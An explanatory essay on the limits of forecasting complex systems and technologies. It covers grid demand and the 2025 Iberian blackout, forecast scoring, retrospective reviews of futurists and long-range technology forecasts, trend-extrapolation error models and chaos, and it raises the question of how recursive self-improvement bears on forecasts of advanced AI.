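# Why complex technologies and institutions are hard to forecast, and what this means for forecasts of advanced AI

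## What counts as a complex system, and as a failed forecast?

A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can infer its overall behaviour by studying each part separately. Examples include economies, ecosystems, power grids, government agencies and large computer programs. Investors, engineers and officials still have to forecast such systems to decide what to build, insure or regulate, and their record is uneven. Some quantities stay close to forecast for years, but crises and accidents often surprise even the people who run the system.

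Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are part of this older problem. Companies and governments now plan around guesses about what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and how this will affect everyone else. One reason to distrust these guesses, specific to AI, is that AI systems may come to speed up their own development. The other reasons apply equally to technologies and institutions that don't speed up their own development, and we need some terms to tell those reasons apart.

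### Interaction, feedback and adaptation

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of a complex system. In *What is a complex system?*, Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) reviewed earlier attempts and argued that some of the features scientists usually list are neither necessary nor sufficient, while others are too vague to be useful. In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) still found no standard definition. They place complex systems between a mechanical clock, which is easy to predict because its parts interact simply, and the roll of a die, which is unpredictable.

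The first property that matters for forecasting is interaction. What one part does depends on what the others do, so adding up studies of each part in isolation gives the wrong result. Feedback is interaction that repeats. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, describe it as parts affecting their neighbours in ways that depend on how they affected them earlier. Foxes and rabbits are the standard example. When there are many foxes, they eat most of the rabbits and then starve, the rabbits recover, and the cycle starts again. In the textbook model, the number of rabbits *x* changes at the rate *Ax − Bxy* and the number of foxes *y* at the rate *−Cy + Dxy*. *A* sets how fast the rabbits would multiply without foxes, and *C* sets how fast the foxes would die off without rabbits. *B* and *D* set how strongly hunting affects the rabbits and the foxes. If *B* or *D* is zero, there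 is no feedback, because one of the populations no longer depends on the other.

Adaptation means that the parts, or the system as a whole, change their own rules of behaviour in response to what happens. Xu and colleagues count adaptability as a core characteristic of complex systems. Wiesner and Ladyman instead require numerous parts and interactions, disorder, feedback and exchange with the surroundings, plus at least one product of these, such as nonlinearity. They find adaptive behaviour only in living or functional systems. Their definition seems more useful for forecasting because it separates the difficulty of predicting a storm, which follows the same physics whatever the forecast, from that of predicting traders and ministries, who may act differently once they have read one.

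### Tomorrow's demand and the next blackout

An electricity grid shows that some things in a system can be much easier to forecast than others. *Forecasting the electricity load from one day to one week ahead* (Cancelo, Espasa and Grafe, 2008) describes how Spain's grid operator forecast demand. The method splits the logarithm of consumption into a trend with a weekly rhythm, the effects of holidays and weather, and a random remainder. In 2006, the operator's hourly forecasts for the next day missed by 1.56% on average, and by more than 5% in about one hour in forty. Nobody had to predict when a given household would switch on its oven, which would have been impossible, because such choices average out across more than 42 million people.

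At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the same grid failed, together with Portugal's. According to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, it was the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind. A panel of 49 members took until March 2026 to complete its final report. According to ENTSO-E's summary (2026), the panel attributed the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differing regulation practices and rapid cuts in generators' output. Voltage rose fast, generators disconnected in a cascade, and the supply collapsed.

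Engineers had planned for simpler failures. Grids normally have to meet the "N-1" criterion, which requires them to survive the loss of any single element. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that an accumulation of circumstances had gone far beyond that criterion. A grid can survive the loss of any one element and still fail when several problems occur together. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) attributes a grid's reliability to both its individual components and the interactions across the whole network.

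Blackouts still follow a statistical pattern. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) starts from the premise that blackout sizes follow a Pareto law: among large blackouts, each doubling in size makes them rarer by roughly the same factor. Researchers disagree about where the law comes from. The paper derives it from the sizes of cities, while earlier work attributed it to grids drifting towards a critical state. Under either explanation, the law helps an insurer estimate how often very large blackouts will happen, but it doesn't help predict the date of any particular one.

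### Four things a forecast can be about

Forecasters may try to predict a measured quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, or a system's behavior, such as a blackout. Forecasters of technology also try to predict when something new will arrive and how it will affect the world around it. People often call all four "prediction" without distinguishing them.

| What the forecast is about | An example from electricity | An example from AI |
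|---|---|---|
| When a technology arrives | In what year will a fusion plant first sell power? | In what year will an AI system first run a long research project unaided? |
| How a measured quantity grows | How much power will Spain use in 2035? | What will the best score on a given test be next year? |
| How a system behaves | Will the grid ride out a sudden swing in voltage? | What will a new model do with access to a company's computers? |
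| What its effects are | What will cheap solar power do to gas producers? | What will AI do to the pay of junior programmers? |

A good forecasting record on one row is little evidence of skill on the others, because each row requires different knowledge. The Spanish operator fitted its daily demand model to 4,473 past days, but mainland Europe had no earlier case of a blackout through rising voltage and a cascade of disconnecting generators. A technology arrives only once, and people can disagree afterwards about whether it has arrived. Its effects depend on what millions of users, rivals and lawmakers choose to do with it once it exists, so a forecaster could name the right year for an invention and be quite wrong about who gains from it. The rows sometimes overlap. If everyone agrees that a technology has "arrived" when a measured quantity passes some threshold, then a forecast of the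 quantity is also a forecast of the arrival. But someone still has to defend the choice of threshold, which is usually what people disagree about.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, complain that advocates of forecasting methods routinely blur the differences between prediction tasks. Estimating the number of flu cases in a city a few days ahead is much easier than foreseeing a flu pandemic months ahead, and success at the first is no evidence about the second. Likewise, an inability to foresee revolutions would not show that prediction is useless in general. They also ask how much had already happened when the forecast was made. A film's opening weekend is a very good guide to its total takings, but by then the studio has made the film, and the forecast is no guide to making a successful one.

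### Ignorance and chance

A forecast can miss because the forecaster lacked data or used a poor model. It can also miss because the system could have gone either way, given everything that anyone could have known at the time. Martin and colleagues compare the first case to predicting the return of a comet and the second to predicting the roll of a die. Better data and models can in principle remove the first kind of error, but the second kind limits the accuracy of even a perfect model.

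The two look the same in a forecasting record. Suppose one forecaster predicts tosses of a fair coin, and another predicts tosses of trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails, without being allowed to look at them first. Both say "50% heads" every time, and both see heads about half the time. But looking at the coin before each toss would let the second forecaster predict every result correctly, while it wouldn't help the first.

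An investigator can add knowledge and see whether the error shrinks. Cancelo and colleagues did this with their daily demand forecasts. In 2006, their average error ten days ahead was 2.82%. When they reran the same model with the actual weather instead of the weather forecast, the error fell to 2.01%, so part of it came from not knowing the weather. They attribute much of the weaker performance in summer to the model, especially in August, when many Spaniards are on holiday. The remaining error might come from habits that a better model would capture, or from people's whims.

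Under this test, an error that shrinks came at least partly from ignorance, but an error that persists might still shrink with a better model. Even the weather is hard to classify. Someone forecasting electricity can treat it as a missing fact, but to a meteorologist it is a chaotic system. Tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so the missing fact may have been impossible to know ten days earlier.

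### Keeping score

Any claim of accuracy needs a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecast must beat to show skill. Martin and colleagues describe a team that, without such a baseline, reported high accuracy in predicting "viral" tweets, meaning those that would pass a certain number of retweets. A naive rule did extremely well on the same task. The Spanish operator used a harder baseline, paying two outside organisations to build rival methods. Over 326 days in 2006 the rivals had average errors of 3.21% and 2.32%, against 1.66% for the operator's own models. Much of the operator's skill evidently came from accounting for Spanish holidays, since its error on weekday holidays was 2.04%, against 9.42% for the rival that made no allowance for them.

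Forecasts of single events are usually probabilities, which have to be judged by other measures. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is fully calibrated, but these forecasts don't distinguish the rainy days from the dry ones.

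The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling cases apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Take three invented forecasts, all for events that then happened:

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is higher tomorrow than today | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
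| A heatwave comes this month | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| A large power plant breaks down this week | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |

The average is 0.74 ÷ 3, or about 0.247. A person who said "50%" to everything would have scored 0.25, so with two good forecasts and one bad one, this forecaster did only slightly better. Had the forecaster put the breakdown at 5%, the average would have been 0.334, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

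Brier scores for forecasts of rare events are misleading unless they are compared with a baseline. If a rule gives a major blackout a probability of zero every day for twenty years, or about 7,300 days, and a blackout happens on one of them, the rule scores 1 ÷ 7,300, or roughly 0.0001. That is almost a perfect score, even though the rule is useless for predicting blackouts.

For quantities, the common measure is explained variance, or R², which is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model's predictions account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It equals 1 minus the sum of the model's squared errors divided by the sum for someone who always guesses the average. If the outcomes are 10, 20 and 30 and the model predicted 14, 20 and 26, its squared errors add up to 32. Guessing 20 each time gives 200, so R² is 1 − 32/200, or 0.84.

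A model can have excellent calibration and still explain little. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier model, by Bakshy and others, of how far links spread on Twitter through retweets. The predicted and actual spread matched almost perfectly on average, with an R² of about 0.98, but the R² for individual links was about 0.34. Martin and colleagues infer that the individual errors come at least partly from chance in the system. They may well be right, but good calibration alone doesn't show this, since the forecaster with the trick coins is also perfectly calibrated and all of that forecaster's errors were avoidable.

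Under any of these measures, one miss is not enough to show that a probability was wrong. The plant in the table above broke down after the forecaster had put the chance at 20%, but events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The breakdown is still evidence, and if a rival had said 60%, it would favour the rival by three to one. Judging a forecaster reliably takes many more cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events. Five or fewer of them will happen about 15% of the time by chance. With a hundred such events, fifty or fewer would happen less than once in ten thousand tries. Martin and colleagues therefore warn against judging accuracy from isolated predictions, especially ones picked out after the event. A single case can disprove a flat claim that something will or will not happen, but a probabilistic forecaster fails by doing no better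 than a baseline over many cases, or by stating chances that are far from the frequencies that follow.

### The question about AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Its speed would depend on how much each round adds to the next. The Spanish grid's failure in April 2025 and the spread of retweets on Twitter were hard to forecast even though neither system was improving itself in this way. Recursive self-improvement would add feedback within the technology being forecast, and it could be the main obstacle to forecasting advanced AI. The question is how much of the difficulty would exist without it, and how much it would add.

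## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Technology forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s are now old enough to check. Most were about things like satellites, power stations and food production, which don't help design their own successors. The accuracy of these forecasts therefore shows how well people forecast technology without recursive self-improvement.

### A hundred forecasts from 1967

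The most famous list of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener named one hundred innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Richard Albright later had a panel grade the list, and it rated about 45% of the forecasts accurate. He published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently scored each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

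Accuracy differed greatly between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, while no other group did better than 50%. The judges gave some of their best scores to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the "pervasive business use of computers". They gave some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

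Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser considers a charitable reading, on which they meant only that most of the items had a good chance, perhaps 65–90% each. He leans against it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" items, on which they would have bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That means a probability between 17% and 83%, so the hundred "very likely" items should all have been above 83%. If they had given each of those hundred items a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

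The hit rate is harder to interpret, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items. Muehlhauser points out that without that baseline, we can't tell which forecasts were surprising and which were obvious. People who sold computers, for example, may have thought it obvious that businesses would use them. Albright wondered whether Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, had made computing more predictable than other fields. Gordon Moore had published his first version of it in 1965, so forecasters of computing could use a measured trend, which forecasters of hibernation didn't have.

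### Sixteen reports and 423 forecasts

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. The foundation chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, dropped one that only repeated other people's forecasts and extracted 769 forecasts from the rest, all looking at least ten years ahead. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, and researchers established what had happened for 435. Mullins then removed 12 extreme misses, leaving 423 for the statistical analysis.

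A forecast counted as a success if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 could miss by three years, and one made 30 years ahead could miss by nine. If the forecasters gave a range of years, the event had to happen within it. By these rules, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

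| Method | Forecasts | Came true on time | Came true at any date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Describing a trend in words | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% | 33% |

(The table omits two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each.)

The gap between measured trends and expert opinion is far too large to be luck. But it's less clear that the method caused it, because each method's forecasts came from only a few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, and all the verbal trend forecasts came from one NASA study. Comparing trends with experts in this sample therefore largely means comparing NASA in the 1970s with RAND in 1964. Accuracy also varied between documents that used the same method.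 Among the measured trends, NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 right, while a UN report on agriculture got 2 of 10.

Success rates also varied by subject. Forecasts about population succeeded 41% of the time, those about technology 37%, and those about the economy only 19% (17 of 91). Mullins notes that more than half of the economic forecasts used games and scenarios, so the weak results may be partly due to the method.

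The study overstates its main finding, that every method beats an uninformed guess. Mullins estimated that a guesser would succeed 21% of the time, then tested whether any method did significantly worse, and none did. Experts succeeded 17% of the time, so for them this result means only that the sample was too small to prove them worse than guessing. Forecasts based on measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing.

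A more serious problem is that the researchers left out 43% of the assessable forecasts because they lacked the time or trustworthy information to verify them. The success rate was 35% without these forecasts, and would be 20% if they had all failed or 63% if they had all succeeded. The 35% figure is probably too high, because some forecasts that are easy to check are also easier to get right. Governments publish figures on population and farm output, for example, and these quantities change slowly. Failed forecasts can be harder to check, because a technology that never appeared tends to leave no records.

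Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. One reason is that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year. That works for "a fusion plant will open in 1995", but it produces odd results for claims about what the world will be like at some date. One of the 12 forecasts removed as extreme misses was a 1967 claim about population in the year 2000. The researchers found that what the forecast described had first occurred in 1965, so they recorded an error of 35 years.

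The same assumption weakens another finding, that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. Timing error can be measured only for events that have happened, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts had a date to compare. The calculation therefore leaves out forecasts of things that still hadn't arrived by 2018, which were the most over-optimistic.

### Do forecasts get worse with distance?

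Mullins found no sign that forecasts become less accurate as they look further ahead. Forecasts ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, those 11–20 years ahead 33%, and those more than 20 years ahead 37%. An earlier study by the same company, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. Of the nine forecast attributes it tested, the only other one that made a significant difference was the method, with quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones.

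The earlier study included short- and medium-term forecasts, while the later one included only forecasts looking at least ten years ahead. Both studies could be right if accuracy falls steeply in the first few years and then levels off. They also covered different subjects, since the earlier study looked only at technology. The later study had just 47 forecasts in its ten-year group, so the margin of error for that group is about 14 percentage points either way, enough to hide a fairly large difference.

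The 30% rule also makes it easier for long forecasts to count as correct. An appendix to the 2018 study calculates a guesser's odds by assuming that the event is equally likely in any of 59 years. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the allowed window is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so the chance of success by luck is (1 + 0.6*t*)/59, or 12% at ten years and 32% at thirty. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, nearly three times the rate expected from luck. The longest-range group did hardly better than luck, since a guesser's chances rise from 23% at 21 years to 38% at 36 years. Measured against luck, the 2018 study also suggests that skill declines as forecasts look further ahead. The easier test for long forecasts can't fully explain the disagreement between the studies, though, because Mullins modelled the 2018 study on the earlier one, and both probably used a similar rule.

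The studies disagree about experts too. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In the 2018 sample, expert forecasts came true least often, regardless of timing. Nearly all of those forecasts came from the RAND report, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general, but it does make the 2013 conclusion look less certain.

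The reviews agree only on computing. Fye and colleagues found, as Albright had, that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. They found the same for autonomous and robotic technologies, but couldn't explain the greater accuracy from their data.

Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts of military technology made 20–30 years ahead and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. But Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that the reviews he examined, including theirs, shared many of the same weaknesses. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and hardly anyone had recorded a baseline for comparison at the time. Tetlock's studies of expert judgement avoid most of these faults, but few of the results he had published by then covered forecasts more than five years ahead. Muehlhauser concluded that he had learned little about whether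 long-range forecasting works.

### Half right or almost always wrong?

In 2022, two people reviewed the record of famous futurists and came to opposite conclusions. One was Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, who thinks that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics had told him that such long-range thinking has a terrible record, so he asked a research group, Arb Research, to score the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having been right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

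| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, ignoring ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. Asimov also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly, with one right and 16 wrong among the predictions that the scorers considered difficult. Karnofsky thought that the three writers were mediocre overall but far from clueless, and that modern forecasts of AI involve much more work than their casual remarks did.

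Dan Luu, a software engineer, argues in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022) that the record is bad. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded the accuracy of those whose predictions were old and clear enough to check. The best of them, Patrick Dixon, scored 10%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu found other people with much better records, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, but he picked them from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison.

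The two men graded different people, so their numbers don't directly contradict each other. But Kurzweil's case shows how much a score depends on the grader. A widely repeated article credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded the same list and got 7%. Earlier assessments that Karnofsky cites fall in between. They rated about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, they rated almost three times as many false as true. Those assessments cover different sets of predictions, but the 7% and 86% scores are for the same list, so the graders must have had very different standards for what counts as true.

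Smaller grading choices also affect the scores. Arb left ambiguous predictions out of its percentages. Counting them as wrong lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, and counting them as right raises it to 56%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. In 1964 Clarke wrote that people might one day conduct business from Tahiti as well as from London. Arb marked this correct, and Karnofsky defends the mark by assuming that Clarke meant business calls. A grader who thought Clarke meant that remote workers would be at no disadvantage could mark it wrong. Luu's grades also depend on how strictly he reads the predictions. He gives Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his predictions as written, and 7 or 8 out of 9 if being roughly right is enough.

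More precise wording would have made many of these forecasts easier to judge. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which is easy to check. He contrasts it with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which could be true or false depending on how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable.

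Karnofsky and Luu also judge predictions by different standards. Karnofsky asks whether people can say anything interesting about the distant future with a reasonable chance of being right, and 45% accuracy is enough for that. It would be a poor result for Luu, even under generous grading, because Luu asks whether one should rely on a futurist's picture of the future. These reviews suggest that specific, confident predictions about technology decades ahead are more likely to be wrong than right, unless they concern something that people have been measuring. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal essay based on impressions from reading old predictions, argues that futurists have judged what would be technically feasible much better than when it would arrive, and that neither they nor anyone else could foresee its long-term social effects.

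### Why a simple trend often does better

Forecasts based on measured trends did best in Mullins's sample, plausibly because a trend can be steady even when the events behind it are unpredictable. The cost of a solar panel, for example, depends on thousands of small changes in factories, materials and finance. Nobody could have predicted each change, but many of them cancel out or add up to a steady rate, much as the choices of millions of Spanish households add up to a predictable demand for electricity. In a 1967 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Kahn and Wiener similarly argued that long-term trends are much easier to project than complex sequences of unique events.

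Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They model *y*, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, as a random walk with drift. Each year *y* changes by a fixed amount *μ*, the drift, plus a random shock with average zero and standard deviation *K*. If *μ* is −0.1, costs fall by roughly 10% a year on average. The shocks are permanent, so a shock that raises the cost in one year also raises it in all later years.

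A forecaster doesn't know *μ* and has to estimate it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster takes today's *y* and adds the estimated drift *τ* times. The forecast then goes wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** In *τ* years there will be *τ* independent shocks, each with variance *K*². Variances of independent shocks add up, so together they contribute *K*²*τ*.
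- **A misjudged drift.** An average of *m* yearly changes has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which multiplies it by *τ* and its variance by *τ*². It contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the total variance of the error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

With ten past changes to learn from (*m* = 10), the formula gives these values, in units of *K*²:

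| Years ahead (*τ*) | From future shocks | From misjudged drift | Total variance | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 *K* |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.47 *K* |

Looking ten times as far ahead makes the typical error about four times as large. The two columns separate the error due to chance from the error due to misjudging the drift, and at ten years each accounts for half of the variance. A much longer record would let the forecaster remove almost all of the error from misjudging the drift, but the error due to chance would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. Since real forecasters also have to estimate *K*, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error, measured against the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is about 1.29 for *m* = 10.

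As a forecast looks further ahead, the exact cost of a technology can become harder to predict even as it becomes more certain that the cost will have fallen. Suppose that *K* is 0.1 and that costs have been falling with a drift of −0.1. The ten-year forecast is that costs will drop to 37% of today's level, and there is about a two-in-three chance that they will end up between 24% and 58%. That range is wide, but all of it is well below today's cost. The chance that costs will be lower than now is 83% after one year and almost 99% after ten.

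The formula also shows when extrapolating a trend beats predicting no change. Both forecasts face the same future shocks, but ignoring the drift adds *μ*²*τ*² to the average squared error, while estimating it from past data adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The trend forecast is therefore more accurate on average if the drift is larger than *K*/√*m*, at any forecast horizon. With ten years of data, the drift has to be more than about a third as large as the yearly noise. In the example it is three times the required size, and at ten years the trend forecast's average squared error is less than a fifth of the no-change forecast's. If there is no drift, extrapolating the last ten years doubles the average squared error at ten years, because the forecaster has mistaken noise for a trend. Coal is close to this case. Farmer and Lafond report that its inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated by a factor of about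 three over 150 years with no long-term direction.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why Mullins found no decline in accuracy for longer-range forecasts. If the technology in the example is due to reach some target cost in ten years, the forecast date will typically be off by about 4.5 years, and the 30% rule allows three. At thirty years, the typical miss is about 11 years, and the rule allows nine. The forecast's chance of success rises from about 50% to nearly 60%, even though its typical error in years more than doubles.

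### Testing the formula on old data

To test whether real technologies behave like this, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 of them, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past date, they estimated the drift using only the five yearly changes before it, then forecast the years that followed. They made 6,391 forecasts in this way, up to 20 years ahead. When scaled by the formula, the errors for very different technologies fell on approximately the same curve.

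The model needed one correction, because a year of fast or slow cost decline tends to be followed by a similar one. This hardly affects forecasts one year ahead but makes distant ones less accurate. With *m* = 10 and a moderate dependence between neighbouring years (*θ* = 0.5 in the model), the variance at one year stays at about 1.1, but at ten years it rises from 20 to about 34.

One weakness is how Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies. They used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They report that their basic results don't depend much on which technologies they include. Still, the evidence for the method is strongest for technologies that kept improving, and an investor in 1970 would have had the most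 trouble predicting which ones those would be.

Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, the yearly noise, *K*, was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the rate of improvement (R² = 0.87). A technology whose costs fall by 10% a year has a *K* of about 0.1, as in the example above, while one that improves five times as fast has a *K* of about 0.4. Farmer and Lafond don't know why this happens, but it suggests that extrapolating a very fast trend will produce correspondingly large errors.

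### Solar panels, reactors and trends that stopped

Solar power is the best-known case of a trend beating official forecasts. The price of solar modules fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 onwards it fell by about 10% a year. Using this record and those of other technologies, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

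Energy models greatly underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper in the 2010s. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compiles 2,905 projections, from the large models that climate researchers use, of how fast solar system costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. On average the models projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected more than 6%. Costs actually fell about 15% a year. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios also showed annual solar installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. Way and colleagues instead extrapolated from each technology's own record, with error ranges, and concluded that a fast switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels.

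Experts were too pessimistic about the cost of solar panels but too optimistic about the cost of nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Extrapolating past costs would have predicted the right direction in both cases, though it would have understated solar's progress after 2010, when costs fell by 15% a year instead of the earlier 10%.

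Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in the trends they studied. They didn't model these breaks, but their tests include the resulting errors, and they judge that breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. This judgment is about technologies on average, so it doesn't help someone who is relying on one that is about to stall.

People who know how a technology works can sometimes foresee a break in its trend. Kurzweil expected computers to improve at an ever-increasing rate, but according to Luu, chip engineers at the time already knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Kurzweil also overstated existing trends. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual gain at 0.2 years per year in the United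 States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Extrapolating either figure would have given a fairly accurate forecast. Around 1970, the futurist Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the top speed of human travel, which had risen from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, but airliners today fly at about the same speed as they did then.

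## Can a system be unpredictable even when its rules are known?

Some systems are unpredictable even when all their rules are known. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the starting state grows until the forecast is useless. Some computations also have no known shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to carry out every step.

### How a small error grows

A system can follow a known rule with no randomness and still be unpredictable. One such rule multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops whatever comes before the decimal point, and repeats with the result. Starting from 0.31415, it gives 0.1415, then 0.415, 0.15 and 0.5. If 0.31415 is a measurement correct to five decimal places, five steps use up all five digits, and the forecaster then has no idea where between 0 and 1 the number lies. Each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by only one step.

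Chaotic systems all behave like this. If the initial error is *δ*₀, the error after a time *t* is roughly

*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀e^(*λt*),

where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some size *Δ*. Setting *δ*(*t*) equal to *Δ* and solving for *t* gives the forecast horizon:

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*₀).

When errors grow exponentially, better measurements extend a forecast only slightly. If errors double every day, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day. Cutting it to a thousandth adds about ten days, and cutting it to a millionth adds about twenty. By contrast, the error of a clock that gains one second a day grows by the same amount each day, so a clock ten times as accurate stays within a minute of the right time for ten times as long.

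### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks stand in a triangle. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 cm. The ball rolls without friction and bounces perfectly. Heninger compares two balls that start on parallel paths, a tiny distance *db* apart:

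1. A ball whose path passes a distance *b* from the centre of a disk hits it at an angle *θ*, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*.
2. The second ball hits at a slightly different angle. The difference, *dθ*, is *db*/(*R* cos *θ*), which is at least *db*/*R*.
3. A bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave the disk on paths that are 2*dθ* apart in direction.
4. They travel at least *L* to the next disk, and by then they are at least 2*L dθ* apart, or (2*L*/*R*)*db*.

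With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, because 5¹² is about 244 million. That is more than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it.

With a launcher accurate to the width of a thousand atoms, a forecaster could predict about eight bounces. Making the launcher a thousand times more accurate would add only about four more, since ln 1000 ÷ ln 5 is about 4.3. Heninger argues that nobody can predict many more bounces than this, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain the more precisely someone fixes its position. A better theory of the table wouldn't help, because the forecaster already knows the rules exactly.

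### Lorenz and the two-week limit

In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three simple equations with chaotic solutions, which became the standard illustration of why weather is hard to predict. In that model, forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if they measure the starting state precisely enough. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that Lorenz made a much more pessimistic argument in 1969. He proposed that some systems have a finite horizon, beyond which forecasters cannot predict however much they reduce the initial error.

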